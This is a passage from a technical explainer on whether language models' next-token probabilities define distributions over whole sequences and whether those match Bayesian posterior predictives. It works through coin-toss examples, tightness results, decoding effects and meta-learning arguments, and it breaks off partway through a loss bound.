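# Do language models represent probability distributions over sequences, and are those distributions Bayesian posteriors?

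## What is the difference between outputting probabilities and representing a distribution?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which an effective model assigns "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones. The probabilities for all the tokens in the vocabulary make up the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

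A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes activations from the text it is given on the way to its output, so they change with every token. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over an enormous amount of text.

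Language models output probabilities, but it is less clear what those probabilities represent. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that training a network to predict sequences from many different sources yields a predictor that forecasts as a Bayesian statistician would, weighting several explanations of the data and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. If that carries over to text, a prompt is evidence about what kind of source produced it, and the model's continuation reflects what that evidence supports. They demonstrated prediction with a coin of unknown bias, which is far simpler than human writing.

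Bayesian descriptions of prediction start from a latent variable, which is an unobserved quantity, such as a coin's bias, on which the observed sequence depends. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A model that uses only the last few words has no information about the setting, and might continue with "three course menu". One remedy is to let words from far back in the document affect the prediction directly. Another is to suppose that each document has its own hidden context, which changes the probabilities of the words in it. That hidden context is a latent variable.

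The prior is the set of probabilities for the latent variable's values before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that value (the likelihood), then rescales the results to add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. To forecast the next observation, a Bayesian takes the forecast that each value of the latent variable would give and averages them, with the posterior as the weighting:

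$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{\theta}P(x_{t+1}\mid \theta, x_{1:t})\,P(\theta\mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the sequence so far and $\theta$ is the latent variable. The left-hand side is the posterior predictive, a distribution over the next observation, whereas the posterior is a distribution over $\theta$. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from conflating the two.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, because their order doesn't help predict later flips.

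### Four claims that sound alike

People who write that a language model "represents a probability distribution" may mean any of these:

1. The model outputs probabilities.
2. The model defines a distribution over sequences, that is, an assignment of probability to every whole string of tokens.
3. The model's predictions match a Bayesian's: they equal the posterior predictive for some stated latent variable and prior.
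4. The model's internal states encode a posterior over that latent variable, and the model uses it to predict.

A network needs only a simple final step to output probabilities. In most cases this step is the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. A network with random weights can therefore output probabilities. So can an image classifier, which might return 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" when given a photograph. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) treats labelling an ambiguous image and answering a text query as two cases of estimating the probability of a response given an input.

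An image classifier outputs probabilities but does not represent a distribution over sequences. It takes in pixels and returns labels, so its output cannot serve as its next input. It assigns no probability to a photograph, or to one photograph following another. Multiplying its label probabilities across an album would treat the labels as independent, and would still give only a probability of labels given the pictures. A next-token predictor takes in tokens and assigns probabilities to the next token, so the chain rule of probability lets us multiply its successive predictions into a probability for a whole string. The network does not need to store these probabilities as a list, and could not, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of a hundred tokens.

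The claim that a model's predictions match a Bayesian's has content only relative to a stated prior and set of hypotheses, ideally written down before anyone looks at the model's outputs. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the two ingredients as a prior over the latent variable and a likelihood, and changing either changes the posterior. If neither is specified, any distribution over sequences qualifies, because its forecasts are the posterior predictive of a Bayesian who gives that distribution prior probability one and never changes their mind. The match also has to hold across histories. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 agrees with a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior over the coin's bias when heads and tails have come up equally often, but after two heads and no tails the Bayesian's forecast is 3/4.

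The claim about internal states is the hardest to make precise, since "encode" can mean several things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. An internal state may carry information about something. That information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can readily use, and the system may actually use it, meaning that the state causally affects later processing. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before later stages can readily use that information.

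Carrying information about a posterior is far too weak a standard for representing it. A posterior is a function of the prompt, so any network that keeps a copy of the prompt in its activations carries complete information about the posterior under every prior. A useful standard must therefore also consider the format of the information and whether the model uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that neural activations correlate with a property, that the model use that information for its task, and that misrepresentation be possible, meaning that the activations can stand for something that is not so. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar information and use conditions but argues that misrepresentation should not be a requirement. That disagreement matters little here, because a good test of use already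 creates a state that conflicts with the actual history. The test replaces the activations produced by one history with those from another and checks how the forecasts respond.

One can hold that a language model's predictions are Bayesian without claiming anything about its internal states. For example, *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) interprets the model's next-token distribution as a posterior predictive, an average over hidden concepts, but does not assume that the model explicitly represents these concepts.

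### Two histories with the same forecast

A coin shows how much a single output leaves out. Suppose a predictor starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias $\theta$, the probability of heads, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,1), a member of the family of distributions whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The probability of a particular run with $h$ heads and $k$ tails is $\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{k}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta($1+h$, $1+k$). The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of that posterior:

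$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{h+1}{h+k+2}$$

After one head and one tail, the posterior is Beta(2,2) and the forecast is 2/4, or 1/2. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the posterior is Beta(51,51) and the forecast is 51/102, which is also 1/2. An observer who sees only the forecast cannot tell which history came before it.

Now the coin lands heads once more. With the short history, the distribution becomes Beta(3,2) and the forecast rises to 3/5, or 0.60. With the long history, the distribution becomes Beta(52,51) and the forecast rises only slightly, to 52/103, or about 0.505.

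The difference grows when the question is about a run of tosses. Starting from Beta(2,2), the probability of ten heads in a row is the product of ten successive forecasts, each of which takes the earlier heads into account:

$$\frac{2}{4}\times\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{4}{6}\times\cdots\times\frac{11}{13}=\frac{2\times 3}{12\times 13}\approx 0.038$$

Starting from Beta(51,51), the factors run from 51/102 to 60/111 and their product is about 0.0015, roughly 26 times smaller. This is because a heavily biased coin, which would produce ten heads fairly often, is still plausible after only two tosses but almost ruled out after a hundred that split evenly. For comparison, the table adds a predictor whose prior puts all its probability on a fair coin.

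| | One head, one tail | Fifty heads, fifty tails | Prior certain of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior over the bias | Beta(2,2) | Beta(51,51) | all on 1/2 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0.22 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Probability of heads next | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, after one more head | 0.60 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| Probability of ten heads in a row | 0.038 | 0.0015 | 0.00098 |

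The forecast for one toss is the average of $\theta$ over the posterior, so it depends only on the posterior's mean. The probability of ten heads is the average of $\theta^{10}$, which also depends on the spread and the tails. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) criticize researchers who judge a network only by comparing its next-token forecasts with those of candidate Bayesians, because posteriors that keep the same mean throughout a sequence give the same forecasts throughout. They instead let the network generate long continuations and treat the frequency of heads in each completed sequence as one draw from the posterior that its outputs imply.

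Two tosses are already enough to separate the columns of the table. Johnson and colleagues start from a coin predictor much like this one. It might output 50% because the coin is fair, or because it lumps together coins with opposite biases that it cannot distinguish, and the 50% looks the same either way. Their remedy is to train models on pairs of independent responses to the same input, so that a model predicts the second response with the first in view. If seeing the first changes the prediction for the second, something was still unknown. They measure the unknown part as

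$$p(y)\,\big[\,p(y\mid y)-p(y)\,\big]$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of response $y$ given that the other response was also $y$. Put in the coin's numbers. With one head and one tail behind it, the predictor gives $0.5\times(0.60-0.50)=0.05$, which is exactly the variance of Beta(2,2). With fifty of each, it gives about 0.0024, the variance of Beta(51,51). For the coin that is certainly fair it gives zero.

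Different posteriors can also give the same next-token forecast in examples that don't involve coins. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The latent variable is the source's position in this cycle, which an observer who starts partway through does not initially know. The probability that the next token is 0 is 1/2 before any token arrives, after "01" and after "10". But after "01" the random bit must be next, while after "10" the source is either at the start of its cycle or one step in. These differences affect the forecast for the token after next, which is 0 with probability 1/2 before any token arrives, 1 after "01" and 1/4 after "10".

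A predictor that handles such cases correctly must hold on to more than it outputs. Ortega and colleagues build this into their description of a network with memory, where each step is a function of this form:

$$(\pi_t, m_t)=f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

The network receives the latest observation $x_{t-1}$ and its previous memory state $m_{t-1}$, and returns a prediction $\pi_t$ and a new memory state $m_t$. For the coin, the smallest memory that works is the pair of counts, heads and tails. Head-then-tail and tail-then-head both give (1,1), so the predictor can treat the two histories as the same from then on. Fifty heads and fifty tails give (50,50), which produces the same prediction as (1,1) for the next flip but a different prediction after that flip is observed.

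*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) defines a predictive sufficient statistic as a summary that gives the next item the same distribution as the whole sequence does. This is a weak requirement if it covers only the next item, because the forecast itself meets it. Someone who knows only that the probability of heads is 1/2 can predict the next toss as well as someone with the full record, but can't update that probability after seeing the toss. A summary that works for the rest of the sequence has to distinguish (1,1) from (50,50), which give the same forecast now but different forecasts after another toss. This stronger kind of sufficiency connects a model's internal states with a posterior.

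Internal states can also differ without changing the output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a hidden state can change in directions that don't affect the token scores the final layer computes from it. So two activation patterns that produce the same next-token distribution might encode two different posteriors, or they might differ in ways unrelated to prediction. Only later forecasts or an intervention on the activations can show which is the case.

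### The posterior over weights is something else

Before anyone applied the term "Bayesian" to prompts, it had an established use in neural-network research, where it referred to a different posterior, one over the network's weights. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019) describes the standard method, which is to place a prior $p(w)$ over the weights and use a training dataset $D$ to infer $p(w\mid D)$, the probability of each setting of the weights given that dataset. Computing this posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so practitioners approximate it. To predict, they run the network many times with weights sampled from the posterior and average the results. Ordinary training instead produces a single setting of the weights, with no distribution over them.

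Ortega and colleagues' argument concerns the posterior $P(\theta\mid x_{1:t})$, where $\theta$ is a parameter of the source of the current sequence and $x_{1:t}$ is the prompt. This posterior starts afresh with each prompt and changes with each token, while the network's weights stay fixed. If the posterior exists anywhere in the network, it is therefore in the activations, although the weights determine how the activations respond to the tokens.

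The two are easy to confuse because they share terms. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses "epistemic uncertainty" for the spread of the posterior over weights, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, use the same term for the spread of the posterior over a coin's bias after a finite number of flips. Both literatures also call their averaged forecast a posterior predictive. Fortini and colleagues note that standard methods, such as ensembles of networks, describe uncertainty about the trained model itself, which they call "a different object" from the one they want. The transformers they study (the network design behind most current language models) output a total uncertainty in a single pass but not the posterior given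 the context. Fortini and colleagues estimate that posterior from how sharply the forecast moves as each observation arrives, which is the same contrast as 0.60 against 0.505.

Shai and colleagues similarly divide the inference involved in prediction into learning the structure of the process that generates the data and working out, from the tokens seen so far, which state that process is in. A predictor learns the structure during training, but it has to work out the state again for every new sequence, even if it has the structure exactly right.

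The two uncertainties can vary independently. Suppose a network has trained on ten million sequences of tosses, each from a different coin. That much data may leave little doubt about what a network should predict after a given run of heads and tails. If someone computed a posterior over the network's weights, every sample from it could give almost the same forecast. But if the network is then given one head and one tail from a new coin, the right posterior over that coin's bias is still Beta(2,2), as wide as it would be for anyone else who had seen two tosses.

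## Does a next-token predictor define a distribution over whole sequences?

The claim that a language model defines a distribution over sequences rests on the chain rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Repeating this step for each token of a string $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gives

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n,\text{end})=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\,P(\text{end}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

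The model outputs every factor on the right, where "end" is a special token that marks the end of a text. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, then gives 0.02 to "sun", 0.05 to "set" and 0.3 to the end token. The first three numbers multiply to 0.0001, the probability that a text begins with "The sun set". Multiplying by 0.3 for the end token gives 0.00003, the probability that "The sun set" is the whole text. Many papers leave the end token out of the formula, as Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) complain in their lecture notes, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*.

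For strings of a fixed length, the products of next-token probabilities add up to one. The probabilities for the last token add up to one whatever came before it, so the total over all strings of length $n$ equals the total over all strings of length $n-1$, and so on down to a single token, where the total is one. Conversely, Cotterell and colleagues note that every valid distribution over finite strings factorizes into next-token probabilities by the chain rule, so in principle this format can express any such distribution.

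### Probability that leaks to endless strings

Real texts vary in length, so there is one exception. If the probability of the end token falls fast enough as a text grows, some of the probability goes to texts that never end, and the probabilities of all finite strings sum to less than one.

Suppose the chance of stopping at step $t$, for a text that has not yet stopped, is $1/(t+1)^2$. That is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The chance that the text is still going after $T$ steps is

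$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}$$

which approaches 1/2 as $T$ grows. Half of the probability never stops. If the chance of stopping is instead a constant $c$, the chance of still going is $(1-c)^T$, which falls to zero, so nothing leaks. Nothing leaks with a stopping chance of $1/(t+1)$ either, even though it shrinks towards zero, because the chance of still going is then $1/(T+1)$. What matters is whether the stopping chances, added up over all steps, grow without limit.

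In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) worked out which kinds of model are tight, meaning free of leakage. They proved that every transformer of fixed depth with a softmax output is tight. So is every recurrent network (a network that carries a memory state from token to token) with a bounded activation function. Recurrent networks that use ReLU, which is unbounded, can leak. Du and colleagues built a tiny one whose chance of stopping starts at 1/2 and falls roughly exponentially without ever reaching zero, so finite strings get only about 70% of the probability. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few, can leak if someone sets its probabilities by hand, but not if they come from counting words in a corpus.

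The proof for transformers depends on the scores being bounded. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the network lie in a bounded region. Attention, which combines information from different positions, takes weighted averages, and an average of bounded vectors is bounded however many there are. A fixed number of continuous layers therefore keeps the final vector in a bounded region, which limits how far the end token's score can fall below the others. After softmax, the end token has at least some fixed positive probability $\varepsilon$ after every possible text. The probability that the sequence hasn't ended after $T$ steps is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

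The theorem gives no useful estimate of $\varepsilon$, which could be so small that a typical text would run for billions of tokens. It also doesn't cover output functions that can give a token zero probability. But Du and colleagues show that even a leaky model defines a distribution, though over finite and infinite strings together rather than finite strings alone.

### Which probabilities are cheap to compute

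A transformer's weights determine the probability of every string, but only implicitly, since finding a probability requires running the network. How much computation this takes depends on what we want to know about the distribution.

Scoring a given string takes little compute. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) note in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that the time grows linearly with the string's length for a recurrent network and quadratically for a transformer. Computing the probability that a text begins with a given phrase takes just as little, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one and drop out of the calculation.

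Computing the probability that a text ends in a given phrase requires summing over every possible beginning. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text of fixed length that ends in the word "love". The model's probability for "love" depends on all the words before it, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of only twenty tokens, there are about $10^{89}$ possible beginnings. The same problem arises for the probability that a word occurs anywhere in the text. Generating a thousand texts and counting how many contain the word gives an unbiased estimate, but a poor one for rare events, because an event with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not turn up.

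The same difficulty arises in finding the probability a model assigns to an answer. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, picture the distribution as a tree in which each branch adds a token and carries that token's probability. Asked for the capital of Scotland, a model might answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." or "It is Edinburgh." These answers follow different paths through the tree. The probability of the answer Edinburgh is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that express it, including those with misspellings, and someone has to decide which paths count. So a model can assign a low probability to one sentence and still assign a high probability to the answer that sentence expresses.

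Tokenization (the splitting of text into tokens) adds another sum, because the same text can be split in more than one way. If a vocabulary contains "sun", "set" and "sunset", the model can produce the written word "sunset" as one token or as two, and the word's probability is the total for both versions. A ten-letter word has up to 512 possible splits, and each extra letter doubles that maximum. Training text uses a fixed splitting rule, so a well-trained model should put most of the probability on the standard split, but softmax always gives the others a little.

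Conditioning on a prompt means restricting the distribution to texts that begin with it, which a next-token model does simply by continuing from the prompt. Conditioning on anything else can be very hard. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, for certain models and certain quick checks on their outputs, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly those of the original model's possible outputs that pass the check. The proof assumes the standard conjecture P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

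### Distributions that next-token models cannot capture

Every distribution over finite strings has next-token probabilities, but a network of reasonable size may be unable to compute them. Lin and colleagues constructed an example in which each string is a logical formula in yes-or-no variables, followed by a list of values that makes the formula true. For example, "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" could precede 1101, which sets A, B and D to true and C to false. A complete string is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. Lin and colleagues give each valid string a weight that depends only on its length, and every other string a weight of zero.

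To determine whether the first value can be 1, a next-token model given the formula must determine whether any list of values starting with 1 makes the formula true. Deciding this for arbitrary formulas is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Lin and colleagues proved that no next-token model can match the distribution if its size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the string. Such a model can't get the set of possible strings right or approximate the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. More training data doesn't help, because the theorem limits what the network can compute with any weights.

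Each way around the limit has a drawback. A lookup table can store any distribution but becomes exponentially large. A model that generates hidden intermediate text before the visible string, such as a chain of reasoning before an answer, can represent more distributions, but computing the visible string's probability requires summing over all possible hidden texts. An energy-based model assigns a score to a whole sequence and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. It can easily represent Lin and colleagues' distribution but is hard to sample from.

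It is less clear how much this affects the prediction of ordinary text. Lin and colleagues trained energy-based models directly and found that these models predicted unseen text worse than comparable next-token models. They then tried a hybrid, which multiplied a next-token model's probability for a text by a learned correction for the text as a whole. The hybrid improved prediction in every setting they tried, on three datasets, but only slightly. This result doesn't rule out large errors on rare passages that require hard logical work, because such errors could have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

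### Next-token models as energy-based models

Despite this limit, autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, are closely related to energy-based models. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) start from the chain rule and establish a one-to-one correspondence between the two in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*.

Suppose, for example, that there are only three possible texts, AC, AD and BE, and that whole-sequence scoring gives them weights of 3, 3 and 4. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first token is A with probability 0.6, the sum for the two texts that start with A, and B with probability 0.4. After A, the next token is C or D with equal probability, and after B it is always E.

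For longer texts, let $r(s,y)$ be the amount that adding token $y$ to the text $s$ contributes to the total score, and let $V(s)$ summarize everything that could follow $s$:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{y}\exp\big(r(s,y)+V(sy)\big),\qquad P(y\mid s)=\exp\big(r(s,y)+V(sy)-V(s)\big)$$

Here $V$ is zero once a text has ended. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text cancels every $V$ term except the one for the empty text, so the product is the exponential of the text's total score, divided by a constant. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* points out that the equation for $V$ is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning.

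Next-token prediction therefore need not be short-sighted, as is commonly suspected. The correct probability for the next token already depends on every possible continuation; A gets 0.6 only because two of the three texts begin with it. But the correspondence holds between mathematical functions, and networks of limited size can't always implement it. Turning a next-token model into an energy-based one is easy, because the logarithm of a string's probability can serve as its score. The reverse conversion requires $V$, a sum over all continuations, which is intractable for Lin and colleagues' formulas. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly describes a next-token model as one that replaces intractable conditional probabilities with learned approximations.

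### Decoding settings change the distribution

A program that generates text can pick tokens with different probabilities from the ones the model outputs. It can always pick the most likely token, drop unlikely tokens before picking, or adjust the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they sum to one.

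If the possible texts are AC, AD and BE, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a program that picks the likeliest token at each step starts with A, which has probability 0.6. It then ends up with AC or AD and misses BE, the most probable text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines finding the most probable complete sequence as a separate problem, and notes that it can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute.

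Lowering the temperature can make the likeliest text, here BE, less likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of A and B at the first step, which increases A's lead, while C and D still split A's probability evenly. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts would instead have made BE more likely.

| | AC | AD | BE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as the model outputs them | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
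| Temperature 0.5, applied to each token | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.308 |
| The same sharpening, applied to whole texts | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.471 |
| Likeliest token each time, ties going to C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Herbold and Lemmerich conclude that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. Changing the temperature can also remove the guarantee that generation stops. Du and colleagues describe a simple model that starts with the token "a" and at each step repeats it with probability 0.7, switches to "b" with probability 0.2 or stops with probability 0.1. Every text sampled from this model is finite, but a program that always picks the most likely token, as happens at temperature zero, will write "a" forever.

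Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities at temperature 1 with no tokens dropped, so these are the natural ones to compare with a Bayesian's. An experimenter who measures how often a model gives some answer at another temperature is measuring a different distribution. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also changes the distribution, but it does so by changing the weights, which decoding settings don't change.

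### Forward and backward models

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to apply the chain rule. A model could also start with the last token and predict each earlier token from the ones after it. Both orders can express the same distributions over sequences. A forward and a backward model that expressed the same distribution would have the same total log loss on every text, but they would divide it differently among the tokens. In 3 × 4 = 12, for example, a forward model would incur loss on the factors but none on the product, because the factors determine it. A backward model would incur loss on the digits of the product, and then much less on the factors, because the product leaves few possibilities for them.

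Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained pairs of models with the same design, settings and text, but reversed the order of the tokens for one model in each pair. For models with 405 million parameters and passages of 256 tokens, the backward model's loss was higher than the forward model's by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French. The forward model also did better in every other language they tried at this size. Reversing the text before building the tokenizer didn't change the result, so the way the tokenizer splits words doesn't explain the difference.

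The forward and backward models have learned noticeably different distributions from the same text. Their losses differ by only 0.76% per token, but log losses add up over a passage. In English the difference comes to about 0.022 per token, or 5.6 over 256 tokens, so the forward model gives a typical passage of that length a probability more than 250 times as high as the backward model does.

The gap grew with the length of the passages and tended to grow with the size of the model. In English, the smallest model, with 4.9 million parameters, did slightly better backward. Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the asymmetry comes from long-range connections in the text, which small models can't exploit in either direction. They attribute it to the difficulty of the computation, and give the example of strings that contain two prime numbers followed by their product. A forward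 model has to learn to multiply, while a backward model has to factor a large number, which is believed to be very hard. In theory the total loss could be as low as 17.6 in either direction, but the forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model only about 30. It is harder to explain why ordinary language should resemble multiplication more than factoring. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can teach each other new ways of speaking only if these are simple to predict forward, but they tested the idea on artificial strings of bits, not language.

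The later paper *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that pretraining favors neither direction, because the lowest loss any model could reach is the same for a text and its reversal. This is true of the training objective, but it doesn't follow that models learn the patterns in both directions equally well, as the paper claims. A network with limited computing power never reaches the lowest possible loss, and it can fall further short in one direction than in the other. The claim also fits badly with the gap between directions that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured.

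A trained network defines a distribution over texts through its next-token probabilities, and that distribution depends partly on the order in which the network had to predict each text's tokens during training. These results count against the idea that the network stores the true distribution over texts and can be queried in any order.

### Why an untrained network qualifies too

The arguments that a language model defines a distribution over sequences don't depend on training. The chain rule applies to any next-token probabilities, and Du and colleagues' theorem covers a transformer with any weights, including random ones. If an untrained network gives each of 50,000 tokens roughly the same probability at every step, a page of Shakespeare is no more likely than gibberish of the same length. The network still defines a valid distribution over sequences, but a useless one, because its forecasts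 hardly change with the prompt.

Training changes which distribution the network defines. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, describes the target as the empirical distribution of all the text in existence. Because a model defines a distribution over sequences by construction, the fact that it defines one is no evidence that it has learned anything, let alone that it predicts as a Bayesian would. Evidence for either has to come from how training on prediction changes the next-token probabilities.

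## Why would training on prediction produce a Bayesian posterior?

Training on prediction pushes a network toward the forecasts with the lowest expected log loss. Ortega and colleagues' claim that those forecasts are a Bayesian's rests on a procedure they call memory-based meta-learning: one network trains on sequences from many sources, and so learns to adapt to a new source through its internal state alone, with its weights fixed. The experimenter chooses a set of sources and a prior $P(\theta)$ over them, then repeats these steps:

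1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a source $\theta$ from the prior, such as a coin with a random bias.
3. Draw a sequence from that source, such as ten tosses of the coin.
4. Feed the network the sequence one item at a time, and add up the log loss of its forecasts. The network never receives $\theta$.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Ortega and colleagues did this for coins with a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells, using 1,000 batches of 100 sequences. No step in the training loop computes a posterior. But the network must predict each toss from input that doesn't identify the coin, so it can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess only by using the earlier tosses.

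### Why the samples are already filtered

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of coin. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Out of 2,000 training sequences, about 1,000 come from each kind. Around 640 of the first thousand begin with two heads, and around 40 of the second thousand do. So about 680 sequences begin with two heads, and about 640 of them, or 94%, come from the first kind of coin. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior probability for that kind of coin after two heads.

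The third toss is heads in about 512 of the 640 sequences and 8 of the 40, or 520 of 680 in total. That fraction, 76%, is the posterior predictive probability of heads. A network that learned only how often heads follows two heads in its training data would therefore give the Bayesian forecast.

Ortega and colleagues describe training sequences that share an opening as samples filtered by Bayes' rule. A source that rarely produces that opening accounts for few of these sequences, and its share is the one Bayes' rule requires. A network can therefore solve an inference problem by curve fitting. Long sequences have too many possible openings for each to appear often enough in training to count what follows, so the network has to generalize from the openings in its training data to similar ones.

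### The mixture has the lowest expected loss

The general argument starts from the expected loss. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to a whole sequence $x$, which is the product of its successive forecasts. Averaging the log loss over sources and then over sequences gives

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log \pi(x)]=-\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

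The loss depends on the sequence and not on which source produced it, so the sources affect training only through $P(x)$, the mixture of all the sources weighted by their prior probabilities.

Now compare the network's expected loss with the loss of a predictor that uses $P$ itself. The difference is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another:

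$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\ \ge\ 0$$

The divergence can't be negative, because $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Setting $z=\pi(x)/P(x)$ and averaging over $P$ shows that the average of $\log(\pi/P)$ is at most $\sum_x\pi(x)-1\le 0$. The divergence is therefore zero only when $\pi$ equals $P$, so the mixture is the unique best predictor.

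It remains to show that the mixture forecasts as a Bayesian does. A forecast from any distribution over sequences is a ratio of two probabilities, that of the longer string over that of the shorter one:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid\theta,x_{1:t})}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta')}=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid\theta,x_{1:t})$$

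The second step is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior predictive.

The prior in this derivation is the frequency with which the training procedure draws each source, not anyone's opinion. A network trained mostly on nearly fair coins should therefore need a longer run of heads before predicting heads with high probability than one trained on coins of every bias.

### Heads, heads, tails, heads

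The mixture averages the probabilities that the sources assign to whole sequences, so its forecasts change as it observes more of a sequence. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mixture's first forecast is 1/2, the average bias, but its later forecasts depend on the earlier outcomes. Averaging only the biases would give a forecast of 1/2 at every step.

Take the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads. Under the uniform prior, the forecast for heads is $(h+1)/(h+k+2)$ after $h$ heads and $k$ tails, so the predictor gives the first toss 1/2 and the second 2/3. Heads then has a forecast of 3/4, so the tail that actually comes up gets 1/4. After two heads and one tail, the last toss gets 3/5. The product is

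$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14\times\frac35=\frac1{20}$$

Averaging the probability of the whole sequence over all biases gives the same number:

$$\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac14-\frac15=\frac1{20}$$

The constant predictor gives this sequence a probability of 1/16, slightly higher than the Bayesian predictor does. The Bayesian predictor therefore does worse here, although it has the lowest loss on average. It does better on lopsided sequences, giving four heads in a row a probability of 1/5, compared with 1/16 from the constant predictor. Over all sixteen sequences of four tosses, weighted by how often random coins produce them, the Bayesian predictor's average loss is about 3.64 bits and the constant predictor's is 4 bits. The difference of 0.36 bits is the KL divergence between them, and training would remove it.

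### The cost of not knowing the source

A predictor that knew the source would do better still, and there is a limit on how much better. The mixture probability $P(x_{1:t})$ is a sum over sources, so it is at least as large as the term for the true source, $P(\theta^*)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta^*)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives

$$\frac1t\Big[-\log P(x_{1:t})+\log P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta^*)\Big]\le\frac1t\log\frac1{P(\theta^*)}$$

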